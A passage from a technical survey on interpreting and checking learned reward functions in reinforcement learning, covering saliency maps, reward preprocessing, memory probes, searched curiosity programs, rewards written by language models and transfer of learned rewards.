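A saliency map gives the gradient of a network's output with respect to each input. For an image, that is one number per pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map instead shows how much the output changes when each patch of the image is blurred in turn.

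Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied both to reward networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In 2024, Wehner and colleagues knew of no other attempt to interpret a deep learned reward. Michaud and colleagues expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger can predict that the driver will reach the airport without predicting each turn. This argument is weaker for a learned intrinsic reward, because it has to guide a learner throughout its lifetime and may also compensate for the learner's faults.

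Michaud and colleagues trained their networks to copy a known reward, using examples from an expert policy. This is easier than learning a reward from people, so they were surprised to find flaws. In CoinFlipGoal, an 11-by-11 grid, the goal is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets 1 for reaching it. The network sees one image from before the move and one from after. Saliency maps showed that its output depended almost entirely on the second image, although the obvious method is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. They guessed that the network outputs 0 if it finds a goal anywhere in the second image and 1 if it doesn't, which works in CoinFlipGoal because an agent standing on the goal hides it. They tested this guess with three handmade inputs.

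| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in a world with a goal in both corners. The network's outputs were wrong there: about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 everywhere else. The agents still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than anything else. They imagined but didn't build the object that destroys goals, which would make this reward fail completely.

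Michaud and colleagues' Atari networks gave a similar result. In Breakout, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball. In Seaquest they highlighted the score display, which changes when the agent earns a point, so the network could detect points without learning anything about the game. Breakout's display changes one step too late to be useful. When they removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as expected from the maps. The agents' returns were harder to predict.

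| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

After the Seaquest reward lost its main cue, agents trained on it did better, relative to agents trained on the true reward, than they had before. Each result is a single figure without a spread, so the rise may be noise, but there is no sign of the collapse the map might suggest.

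Michaud and colleagues conclude that these maps give equal weight to every change in output, regardless of its effect on behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive constant changes every output without changing behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change behaviour a lot, even if the outputs barely change. The maps therefore flag many changes that are irrelevant to behaviour, but they are useful for suggesting hypotheses to test with hand-made inputs.

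For a reward network with memory, the input is the whole lifetime so far, and a saliency map would show which earlier steps affect the current reward. A map computed from gradients can miss the most important step. Suppose one memory unit records the discovery of the goal as tanh(5x), where x is the extrinsic reward from the last step of episode 12. With x = 1, the unit's value is 0.9999 and its gradient with respect to x is only 0.0009, so the map would be nearly blank at that step. Setting x to 0 moves the unit from 0.9999 to 0. Deleting events one at a time and rerunning the network is therefore safer than taking gradients, and is in effect an automated version of the scripted-history test. Deletion can still miss events that are repeated. If an agent has returned to the goal a hundred times, deleting any one of those visits may change nothing.

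### Simplifying the reward before plotting it

Since shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove it before plotting anything. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which rewards count as equivalent. They treat two rewards as equivalent if the rewards differ only by potential-based shaping.
2. Represent the potential as a table or a small neural network Φ with adjustable parameters θ, and let the candidate reward r′ be the original reward plus the shaping that Φ gives.
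3. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards. One option is the average of |r′|, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change in r′ from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.
4. Adjust θ by gradient descent until the cost stops falling, then plot r′.

The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so the reward can come from any kind of network.

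In one example, Jenner and Gleave used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They added shaping based on the distance to the goal, which made the heat map complicated and the goal hard to recognise. Their procedure recovered something close to the original reward. It also worked when the added potential was random, and for a second reward that favours one diagonal path.

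Jenner and Gleave judged the results by looking at plots, and the plots of learned rewards were less clear than those of shaped copies of the true reward. They trained rewards on the same grids from simulated preferences and from expert behaviour. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the rewards from preferences, but the plots stayed noisy. The rewards from expert behaviour differed even more from the true reward, and no shaping could close the gap. In Mountain Car the preprocessed rewards were clearly simpler, though still noisy. Since preprocessing had recovered clean rewards from the shaped copies, they think the remaining noise shows real errors in the learned rewards.

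In the distance example, the procedure deletes the part of the reward that shows at every step whether the agent is getting closer. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that an agent might learn differently from the plotted reward than from the original. The removed part is therefore worth plotting too, to see how a learned reward guides exploration. This needs no extra computation, because the procedure has already computed Φ. In the distance example, Φ with its sign reversed would be a map of how close each cell is to the goal.

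The procedure can also add guidance. In the three-state chain, with the option of waiting in either of the first two states, the only nonzero reward is the 1 for the last move, so the absolute values add up to 1. With the ideal potential, only small penalties for waiting remain, and the absolute values add up to 0.19, the lowest total any potential can reach. Minimising the sparsity cost therefore produces a reward that gives nothing at the goal and penalises every delay. A reader who assumed the plot showed the designer's intention would conclude that the goal doesn't matter.

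When the reward depends on history, the result depends on which inputs the potential can use. A potential over positions can't remove a rule such as "reward new cells until the agent finds the goal", because the reward for a given cell changes over the agent's lifetime. A potential over whole histories can move all the intrinsic reward of an episode to its last step. This requires no optimisation, only adding up the rewards and adjusting for discounting, as PBIM does.

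That form might be quite readable. In Random ABC, after any chosen history, it would give one number for an episode ending at A and another for an episode ending at C, and the difference between them decides whether the reward favours exploring. It would leave out only how the reward guides the agent before the episode ends, which affects how fast agents learn.

### What does the memory hold?

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a known fact from a network's internal state. For the four rooms, an investigator could run the frozen reward network on a few hundred lifetimes and save the 64 memory values m at every step, along with whether the agent had found the goal, how often it had visited a certain cell, and how many steps had passed. For each fact, the investigator would then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·m + b predicts it. The probe has to be tested on lifetimes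 not used for fitting, because successive steps of one lifetime are nearly identical.

A probe can score highly on a network that tracks time but keeps no record of whether the agent has found the goal. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding the goal in each episode until it succeeds. Over 200 episodes, a probe that uses only the episode number and predicts "found" from episode 7 onwards would be right about 97 percent of the time. To avoid this problem, the investigator can compare lifetimes at the same step, half with the goal found and half without. Probing an untrained network of the same design is also useful, because a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of its inputs too.

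After these checks, an accurate probe still shows only that the information is present. Suppose that two memory units both record the discovery of the goal and that the reward depends only on the first. A probe that reads the second unit would be perfectly accurate, and nothing it reads would affect the reward. To find out whether the network uses what the probe has found, the investigator has to change it:

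$$m' = m + \frac{\text{target} - (w \cdot m + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The edit is the smallest change to the memory that makes the probe give the target value. If the agent has found the goal and the investigator edits the memory so that the probe gives "not found", a network that uses this information should start rewarding new cells again. An edit of the same size in a random direction is a good control. The investigator should also check that the probe for elapsed time gives the same answer as before, since otherwise the edit has changed two things. If the reward doesn't respond, the network may still use the discovery of the goal, because it could be reading another copy of it, like the first unit in the example. The advantage over replacing the entire memory is that the edit tests one stored fact.

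Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, also object that decoding measures only correlation. They use a stricter comparison called state machine simulation, which Mikulik and colleagues used earlier on trained agents. It requires a task with a known Bayes-optimal solution. One small network learns to translate the agent's memory states into the Bayes-optimal ones, and another learns the reverse. The researchers then measure the error in the translated states and the return lost when actions are chosen from them. The agent and the Bayes-optimal solution count as equivalent only if both the error and the lost return are small in both directions.

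By this standard, agents with recurrent memory often behaved almost optimally without having the optimal representation. One likely reason is that several memory states can stand for the same belief. In Random ABC, an agent that learns A is worth 0.2 and then C is worth 0.1 ends up with the same belief as one that learns them in the opposite order. If a network has a different memory state for each order, its memory states can be translated into beliefs, but that belief can't be translated back into a single memory state.

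Kuo and colleagues got a closer match to the optimal representation by adding a module that learns to predict the next observation and reward. In tasks where the agent has to actively seek information, only agents with this module learned both the optimal policy and the optimal representation. One such task is a bandit with eleven levers. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 pays 5.

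The comparison would be harder for a reward network. The optimal beliefs in Random ABC are easy to write down, but the best reward also depends on what the agent has learned so far. Two agents that have each visited A and C once may need different rewards if one has a nearly random policy and the other already walks reliably to A. The reference solution would have to include the learner's state, and nobody seems to have worked one out.

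### Learned optimisers

Researchers have had more success interpreting other learned parts of the training process. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to act as optimisers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change of weights. They did this on four problems, from linear regression to recognising handwritten digits, and analysed the best network for each.

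First they froze the network's memory, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting weight change. The slope of the curve is the learning rate. A curve that flattens at both ends means the network limits the effect of large gradients, and a curve shifted up or down means it has built up momentum from earlier steps. Then they looked for fixed points, which are memory states that don't change while the input is constant. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the memory well, and its eigenvalues give the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step.

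They found standard techniques, such as momentum and limiting large gradients, and a new way of lowering the learning rate when gradients are large. In two of the four problems, the network's memory drifted along a path even when the gradient was zero, and the learning rate changed as it drifted. The network had in effect stored a learning-rate schedule for problems like the ones it had trained on, which looks like a fitted rule in the sense used earlier for rewards.

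The evidence for these interpretations varies. In some cases, the momentum eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and the learned optimiser also performed like momentum. One network seemed to adjust its learning rate to the layer and type of each weight, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is correlational, not causal. They also didn't rebuild an optimiser from the mechanisms they identified.

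Of the analyses of learned training components covered here, this one best fits a reward network with memory, because it was designed for small recurrent networks. An investigator could freeze the memory at any point in a four-rooms lifetime and map the reward for entering each cell. Comparing the maps from just before and just after the agent finds the goal would show the change of rule. In Non-stationary ABC, the investigator could script an agent that goes to B in every episode and always receives −0.5, although no trained agent would behave like this for long. If the network's rewards still changed near episode 250, the cause would have to be something like an internal clock, because nothing in the input changes.

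The eigenvalues would show how long the network can retain information. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a trace falls to 37 percent after 1,000 steps and to less than 1 percent after 5,000. If that were the slowest mode, and the network had no separate fixed point for "goal found", it would retain information about the goal only as long as the agent kept going back to it. A scripted agent that finds the goal and then avoids it for 50 episodes would test this.

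### A learned objective rewritten as a formula

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, learned part of the objective that an agent uses to update its policy. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy, and they replaced this limit with a small network that computes a penalty. The network's output depends only on r, the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average. They used so few inputs partly because more would have made the network harder to analyse.

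With two inputs, a heat map can show the whole function. Lu and colleagues plotted how the objective changes with r and found two consistent features. If an action has done badly and its probability has already fallen a lot, the objective pushes the probability back up. If an action has done well, the objective encourages it more and more cautiously as its probability rises. They then wrote both features as a formula. For actions with a negative advantage, the penalty is

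$$f(r, A) = \text{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - 0.6 \tanh(\log(r)A / 0.6)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The agent maximises rA minus this penalty. For A = −1, the maximum is at r ≈ 0.56, so an update lowers the action's probability to a little over half its old value and resists going further. PPO merely stops pushing beyond its limit.

They confirmed this reading by training new agents with the formula. These agents matched those trained with the network and did better than PPO across the simulated robot tasks, with 10 seeds per task. The heat maps also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding these to the formula didn't improve performance, so Lu and colleagues suspect they are artefacts. Policies trained with either the network or the formula also stayed more random than PPO's. A learned component can therefore encourage exploration without any bonus for novelty, which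 is another reason to look beyond the reward when explaining why an agent explores.

Nobody can draw a heat map of a function of 20,000 steps, but the confirmation step would still work. If an investigator thought that the four-rooms network followed the explore-then-exploit rule, training new agents on exactly that rule would show whether the rest of the network's output affects their training. It wouldn't show that the network is free of flaws, because a simplified model may lack failure modes that the original has, as Michaud and colleagues point out.

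The search for a formula can be automated. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed synthetic inputs to learned algorithms and used an evolutionary search to find formulas that gave similar outputs. They found that this doesn't scale well to algorithms that are recurrent or have many inputs, and the reward networks of Zheng and colleagues are recurrent and have many inputs. An investigator would probably have to search for a formula in a few chosen summaries of the agent's history, such as visit counts and whether the agent has found the goal. The search could then find only rules that those summaries can express.

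### A discovered update rule

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes a much larger system. A network defines the loss that agents use to update their policies, and a process like the outer loop improves this network over many agents and environments. Each agent also makes predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance, so the process can discover what is worth predicting. Oh and colleagues report that these predictions capture features of upcoming events on moderate time scales, such as large rewards and how random the agent's policy will be. The page states this in one sentence and refers readers to the article for the analysis.

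The same idea suggests a probe that uses a reward network's memory to predict future events instead of past ones. In Non-stationary ABC, the probe would predict the number of episodes until the next swap. Success would support the view that the reward anticipates the swap, but showing that the warning just before a swap depends on this information would again require editing the memory.

Oh and colleagues have published the trained weights of one of their rules, Disco103, so others can examine it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) argues that the rule can't account for how a partner will respond to the agent's learning, because it was discovered in environments that don't adapt to the agent's policy. According to the paper, such a frozen rule can detect a partner's adaptation only indirectly, after that adaptation has changed what the agent experiences.

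This argument is based on how the rule was trained, and one can make similar arguments about a learned reward without examining the network's internals. In the worlds of Zheng and colleagues, an object's value never depended on how often the agent had visited it. Their networks therefore could not have learned how to handle an object that loses value with each visit. Giving them a scripted history with such an object would show how they respond.

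## Are rewards written as programs easier to check?

A reward function written as a short program can be read directly. Researchers have found such programs by automatic search, had language models write them, and fitted formulas to networks they had already trained. A reader can see from the code exactly which inputs the reward can depend on, often how large it can get, and sometimes how an agent could cheat it. The code is much less useful for predicting how an agent will behave while it learns from the reward, even when the program is only a few lines long.

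### A search over small programs

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for programs that compute an intrinsic reward from the agent's state, its action and the next state. Each program connects a few modules so that the output of one becomes the input of another. The modules include neural networks, buffers that store recent values, distances, averages and losses. A loss is a quantity that the program's networks learn to reduce during the agent's lifetime. A new agent gets the program but none of the trained weights, so the networks learn only from that agent's experience. Their changing weights act as the program's memory.

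Each module accepts and produces only certain types of value, such as a number, a state, an action or a list of 32 features. The types adapt to the environment, so the same program can run in very different ones. For example, a module that turns states into features uses an image network if the states are images and an ordinary network if they are lists of numbers.

Alet and colleagues allowed at most seven modules per program. Two automatic checks removed bad programs before any agent trained on them:

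- **Duplicates.** Many programs look different but compute the same thing. The check starts two programs from identical random seeds, feeds both the same fake experience for tens of steps and compares their outputs.
- **Empty losses.** Some losses can reach their minimum without any use of the data. If the loss is the squared size of a network's output, the network can learn to output zero for every state. The check treats each network as able to become any function, and rejects the program if some network could minimise its loss while ignoring the input.

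The first check involves running the programs, so it can miss differences that appear only after hundreds of steps. The second is a proof about the code, but it covers only what the networks learn, not whether an agent could collect the reward in some useless way.

About 52,000 programs passed, and Alet and colleagues began testing them in one grid world, where an agent can move forward or rotate. Each program's score was the number of different cells the agent visited in a lifetime of 2,500 steps. To save time, they predicted the score of each untried program by averaging the scores of the ten tried programs whose operation counts were most similar. These predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the real scores, which accounts for about 29 percent of the variance. Earlier results suggested that this would be enough to find 88 percent of the best programs after trying half of all the programs,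 so they stopped at about 26,000. They also cut off programs that fell far behind the leaders. The whole search took 13 GPU-days. Only about 0.5 percent of the programs were clearly better than the rest.

None of these programs takes the extrinsic reward as an input, so none can respond to whether the agent has found a goal. An investigator can establish this by reading the list of inputs, whereas with a reward network they would need many scripted histories to make the same claim with any confidence.

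### Reading the winners

The best program, which Alet and colleagues named FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition), has only five operations:

1. Feed the current state to a network f.
2. Feed the next state to the same network.
3. Compare the second output with the action that the agent took, which gives a loss.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.
5. Output the distance between the two outputs as the intrinsic reward.

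As a formula, the reward is

$$i_t = \lVert f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t) \rVert$$

The network learns to guess the agent's last action from the state the agent ended up in. The agent earns a high reward for moving between two states for which the network would guess different actions.

Each step is easy to follow, but it's hard to see why this should make an agent explore. An agent that keeps turning left and then right without leaving its cell sees one view after every left turn and another after every right turn, so the network learns to predict "left" from the first view and "right" from the second. If the outputs were probabilities, the distance between the two predictions would approach √2 at every step. An agent that walks straight down a long corridor always takes the same action, so the network predicts "forward" everywhere and the reward falls towards zero. This suggests that FAST should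 favour turning on the spot over visiting new cells. Yet agents trained on FAST visited more cells on average than agents trained on any other program in the search. They can't have spent much of their 2,500 steps turning on the spot, though a stronger learner might learn to do it more.

Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST. The other three were variants of a program that Alet and colleagues found hard to understand at first. With a colleague's help, they eventually worked out that it resembles cycle-consistency, an image-generation technique in which a network translates an image and then translates it back.

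The program has three networks. One, r, has random weights that never change. The other two, f and b, train together, and the reward is

$$i_t = \lVert b(f(s_t)) - b(f(s_{t+1})) \rVert$$

Both f and b learn to make b(f(s_t)) match the random features r(s_t), and b also learns to make b(f(s_{t+1})) match f(s_t). The program is hard to read because b has to satisfy both losses at once. According to Alet and colleagues, the losses make f predict the random features of the next state and make b go back one time step. They conclude that the reward combines prediction error, which is higher in places the agent hasn't visited, with the distance between the random features of successive states.

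In their equations, if f and b learn to predict perfectly late in a lifetime, then b(f(s)) equals r(s) for every state the agent visits, and the reward becomes the distance between r(s_t) and r(s_{t+1}). This distance doesn't depend on how often the agent has visited those states, so unlike the error in random network distillation, the reward doesn't fade to zero.

Both programs give a reward for the distance between two outputs of the same function. A distance is never negative, so an agent that leaves a state and returns is rewarded in both directions, which potential-based shaping would not allow. This is easy to see once someone has worked out what the programs compute, but for the second program, working that out took most of the effort. It has only seven operations and fits in a small diagram, yet the people who built the language did not immediately see its rule.

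### A switch that runs on the clock

A second program decides how to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task's reward r. Alet and colleagues tried 2,500 candidates of at most five operations in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and the best one was

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\, i_t + (t/T)\, r_t}{1 + i_t}$$

where t is the current step and T is the length of the lifetime. This is a weighted average of the two rewards. The weight on the task's reward is t/T, which rises from 0 to 1, and the weight on the intrinsic reward is 1 + i − t/T, which falls from 1 + i to i. The table gives the result for an agent that reaches a goal worth 1, and for one that enters a cell without a goal.

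| Point in the lifetime | Goal, i = 0.1 | No goal, i = 0.1 | No goal, i = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 percent | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| End | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The formula shifts the agent from exploring to exploiting according to how much of its lifetime has passed, regardless of what it has found. In the four rooms, an agent that finds the goal in episode 12 of 200, at most 6 percent of the way through its lifetime, gets 0.15 for it but would get 0.19 for entering an empty cell that is twice as novel. An agent that still hasn't found the goal after 95 percent of its lifetime gets almost nothing for continuing to search, although searching is the only useful thing it can do. The reward that Zheng and colleagues trained for the four rooms did respond to finding the goal.

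The language would have allowed a combiner closer to that, since combiners can store past rewards in a buffer and could in principle have used them to tell whether the agent had found any reward. But the lander receives a reward at every step, so this check would have been of little use there, and nothing in the search favoured programs that made it.

The formula also makes it possible to work out what would happen outside the conditions of the search without training an agent. If an agent lives longer than the T it was given and i = 0.1, one line of algebra shows that the weight on the intrinsic reward becomes negative once t exceeds 1.1T. From then on, the combined reward penalises novelty. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to know the length of the lifetime in advance.

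Alet and colleagues then tried the programs in quite different environments, where the best ones did about as well as published curiosity methods.

### Rewards that language models write

A language model can write a reward function directly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot environment and a task description, and asked for a reward function in Python. It requested 16 versions at a time because the code sometimes failed to run. Over five rounds, it trained an agent on each version, gave the best one back to GPT-4 with a summary of the training, and asked for improvements. The summary lists the value of each reward term throughout training, because a final score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

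Eureka's rewards describe a task, such as holding an object near its target angle, and are not meant to encourage exploration. But they are a good test of readability, because the code comes with helpful names. One published example is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. It contains a term called "angular velocity penalty", which applies when the object spins faster than 0.5. The size of the penalty is

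$$0.2 \times e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

where ω is the speed. At a speed just above 0.5 the agent loses 0.2 per step, and at 1.5 it loses about 0.001. Past the threshold, the faster the object spins, the smaller the penalty. Someone who read only the name would believe the opposite. The arithmetic is simple to check, but it doesn't show whether the mistake matters, because the hand may rarely spin the object that fast.

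Later systems search more systematically. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the language model several earlier reward functions with the recorded values of their terms and asks it to combine the terms that worked. For humanoid robots, *InterEvolve* (2026) has the language model change the structure of the program and uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that Metoyer used, to tune the constants. Before the robot moves, a validator discards any program that breaks the rules, for example by reading an undeclared variable. *InterEvolve* keeps a change only if it also helps from new starting positions.

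*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong in tasks, mostly in MiniGrid, where rewards are rare and rewarding intermediate steps can help an agent explore. Its reward functions receive the agent's position, what it is carrying and a description of recent events. A function can store information during an episode, but that information is erased at the end, so the reward can't depend on whether the agent found the goal in an earlier episode. As with Alet and colleagues' programs, the interface alone rules out a reward that encourages exploration until the first success and then stops for the rest of the agent's lifetime.

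Wang and colleagues found two common faults. In one, which they call reward flooding, a function gave 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5 percent of the time. A reader could have predicted this, because with the agents' discount of 0.99, endless steps forward are worth up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the episode. In the other, the language model misunderstood the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. They also saw a few rewards that seemed too small to help, but these were hard to tell apart from ordinary training failures.

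When the language models had a complete description of the interface, every function evaluated passed automatic checks for syntax and for invalid actions or variables. The agents' success still varied widely. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for functions written in a single attempt.

| Language model | DoorKey, success (%) | KeyCorridor, success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
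| Haiku 4.5 | 79 ± 42 | 52 ± 44 |
| Opus 5 | 91 ± 28 | 84 ± 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 63 ± 40 |

To find out where the variation came from, they trained agents on five reward functions with five random seeds each. In DoorKey, the choice of function accounted for about 96 percent of the variance (interval 66 to 100 percent). In KeyCorridor, which has more rooms and doors, it accounted for about half, but that estimate was too uncertain to mean much. In DoorKey at least, something in the code made one function work and another fail, and the automatic checks didn't detect it.

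Checks based on training runs can mislead too. Wang and colleagues flagged a reward as suspicious if agents collected a lot of it but rarely solved the task. When they removed this rule, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent, though with only three runs each. The rule probably raised false alarms that led the language model to rewrite good reward functions. In simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the rule flagged the reward in every round, and the language model kept removing useful terms from it.

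Some methods produce no code to read. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to a second intrinsic reward, a language model's rating of how much the contents of a state matter for the task. An investigator would have to test this rating the same way as a reward network, by changing the input and recording the output.

### Turning a trained network into a formula

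Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to produce a learned algorithm. Using their own judgement, they rated interpretability as bad for neural networks, medium for formulas fitted to networks, and good for programs written by a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini). They studied optimisers and objectives, not intrinsic rewards, but each form ought to be about as hard to read when it encodes a reward.

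Fitting a formula to a network with the evolutionary search described earlier is called symbolic distillation. The search software can trade accuracy for simplicity, but Goldie and colleagues kept the most accurate formulas because they produced better agents.

| Learned component | Inputs | Fitted formula | Language model's program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on policy changes | 2, in several transformations | About as good as the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
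| Simple optimiser | 8 | Struggled | Best |
| Larger optimiser | 20 | Failed | Failed |

The search trained only one copy of each component, so training another could change the ranking. The decline as the number of inputs grows is easier to believe, because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length. Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt symbolic distillation for networks with memory. A network with 19 inputs and a window of 20 steps would need 380 variables. Even if four numbers described each step, a reward network for the four rooms would need 400 variables to cover one episode of 100 steps, and a lifetime has 200 episodes.

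Their formulas are short but often unclear. One contains the expression sin(cos(relu(−0.06))), which equals about 0.84. Goldie and colleagues note that such constants can obscure what a formula does. Another formula can be rejected just by reading it, without an experiment. This formula, for the larger optimiser, was fitted after training on a simulated four-legged robot and uses only two of its 20 inputs, one of which is random noise. It changes every weight in the agent by about 0.0004 plus a little noise, regardless of the current gradient, so it can't train anything.

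The language model's programs are easier to read partly because they have descriptive names and comments on each step, and partly because they resemble what people already know. The search needs a hand-designed algorithm to start from, and the best program for the recurrent optimiser stayed very close to Adam, a standard method. A search for an exploration reward could start from a count bonus or a prediction error, and would quite possibly end with something similar.

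Two of the programs show how much a reviewer can learn from reading the code. The program for the larger optimiser, from the same robot task, divides each update by dormancy plus 0.0000001, so if dormancy is zero, the update becomes ten million times larger. That may have contributed to the program's failure, although Goldie and colleagues attribute it to the number of inputs. The other program limits how far a policy can change in one update, but the limit doesn't apply to actions that did worse than average, so the agent can abandon an action after one bad result. PPO's own limit applies whether an action did better or worse than average. A reviewer might well call this difference a bug, yet agents that used the program did well in environments it wasn't trained on.

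### A reward with twelve numbers

The reward that Metoyer searched for is probably the most readable, with four needs and three numbers for each. Every need starts an episode at 0.5, and an event that empties it gives a reward of 0.25 times the need's weight. The table shows how much each of the two selected rewards gives for the first event of each kind in an episode.

| First event of the episode | Reward found by CMA-ES | Reward found by random search |
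| --- | --- | --- |
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Picking something up | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Dropping something | 0.24 | Slightly negative |
| Toggling a door or box | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the CMA-ES reward, only the need for new views refills, so the agent can collect each of the other three bonuses only once per episode. The first column adds up to 0.64. Metoyer used this sum to predict that learning would collapse, before running the reset test described earlier. Only training runs could show that agents would then do worse than with no added reward.

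The rewards in the two columns appear to encourage different behavior. One gives 16 times as much as the other for the first pickup, and only one rewards dropping things. Yet the agents trained on them differed reliably only on a task not used in the search.

It is also unclear whether the large reward for dropping something helps the agent. The search may have found that it helps in UnlockPickup, where the agent can carry only one object and has to put down the key before it can pick up the box. But among the 120 candidates drawn at random, those with a positive weight on dropping scored lower on average than the others (0.105 against 0.171). The association was positive only when Metoyer included the CMA-ES candidates, and CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around early winners, so a feature can become common among them without being useful. Setting the drop weight to zero and training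 new agents would test the explanation directly.

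## Do learned rewards transfer to new agents and tasks?

Transfer means using a learned reward after the learner changes from A to A′ or the task distribution changes from P to P′. The unfamiliar task that distinguished Metoyer's two searched rewards tested transfer.

Let J(r; A, P) be the average lifetime return of learner A when it trains on reward r in tasks from P. Two quantities describe how well an old reward r* transfers:

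$$\text{gain} = J(r^{*}; A', P') - J(r_{\text{ext}}; A', P')$$

$$\text{shortfall} = J(r'^{*}; A', P') - J(r^{*}; A', P')$$

Here r_ext is the task's own reward, and r′* is the reward that a new outer loop would find for A′ and P′. A reward can have a positive gain and still be far worse than one made for the new situation. The studies below compare learned rewards with extrinsic rewards or standard bonuses, which gives evidence about the gain. None of them ran the second outer loop needed to measure the shortfall.

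The table shows transfer results for four kinds of reward: networks Zheng and colleagues trained in grid worlds, networks Pappalardo and colleagues trained for robot arms, Alet and colleagues' programs, and Metoyer's 12-parameter formula.

| What changes | Grid-world network | Robot-arm network | Programs | 12-parameter formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task, same distribution | Helped | Helped as much as in training | Not tested | Helped |
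| Meaning of the actions | Helped | Not tested | Changed along with the task | Not tested |
| Learning algorithm | Helped | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Class of task | Not tested | Large drop in success | About level with published bonuses | Helped on one related task |
| Observation space | Not tested | Not tested | Changed along with the task | Not tested |

### Reversed controls

Zheng and colleagues tested transfer in Random ABC, the 5-by-5 room with three objects. They froze the reward network and used it to train new agents with different controls. Some agents had left and right reversed, as well as up and down, while others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The reward was still useful to both groups.

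Zheng and colleagues explain that the network rewards changes of state rather than actions, so a new agent is rewarded in the same cells as before and has no old habit to unlearn.

For the reversed controls, this result follows almost entirely from the design. A new agent's random starting weights favour no action on average, and the policy gradient treats all actions alike, so if the reward network ignores actions, swapping their labels can't change the average learning curve. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the network ignores actions. It might not have, because Zheng and colleagues define its input as the whole history, including actions. In training, "left" always had the same effect in the same cell, so the network could have learned to reward the action instead of the agent's arrival in a cell.

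The diagonal moves are a harder test because they create transitions that no agent made in training. An agent can cross the room from corner to corner in four moves instead of eight. If the network rewarded every stage of a fixed walk, the agent would get no reward for the stages that a diagonal move skips. But walks in this room are so short that a reward for reaching the right object might be enough to guide the agent.

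MAML and RL², which transfer a policy, did poorly with reversed controls, although RL² had beaten the learned reward with the ordinary ones. An RL² agent has a memory, so it could in principle notice that pressing "left" moves it right. But it had never encountered reversed controls in training, so training gave it no incentive to check for them. Training RL² with reversed controls in half of its lifetimes might have fixed this, but the learned reward doesn't need such training. Zheng and colleagues also report that they could not apply either policy after adding actions or changing the learning algorithm.

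Policy transfer has also improved since 2020. Grigsby and colleagues report a policy that adapts to new environments and generalises to reward functions outside its training set, while matching supervised meta-reinforcement learning on the kinds of task it trained on. Their policy handles new goals, whereas the 2020 experiment kept the goals and changed the controls, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, what a policy learns is not always as brittle as it was in Random ABC.

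### Is that a change in dynamics?

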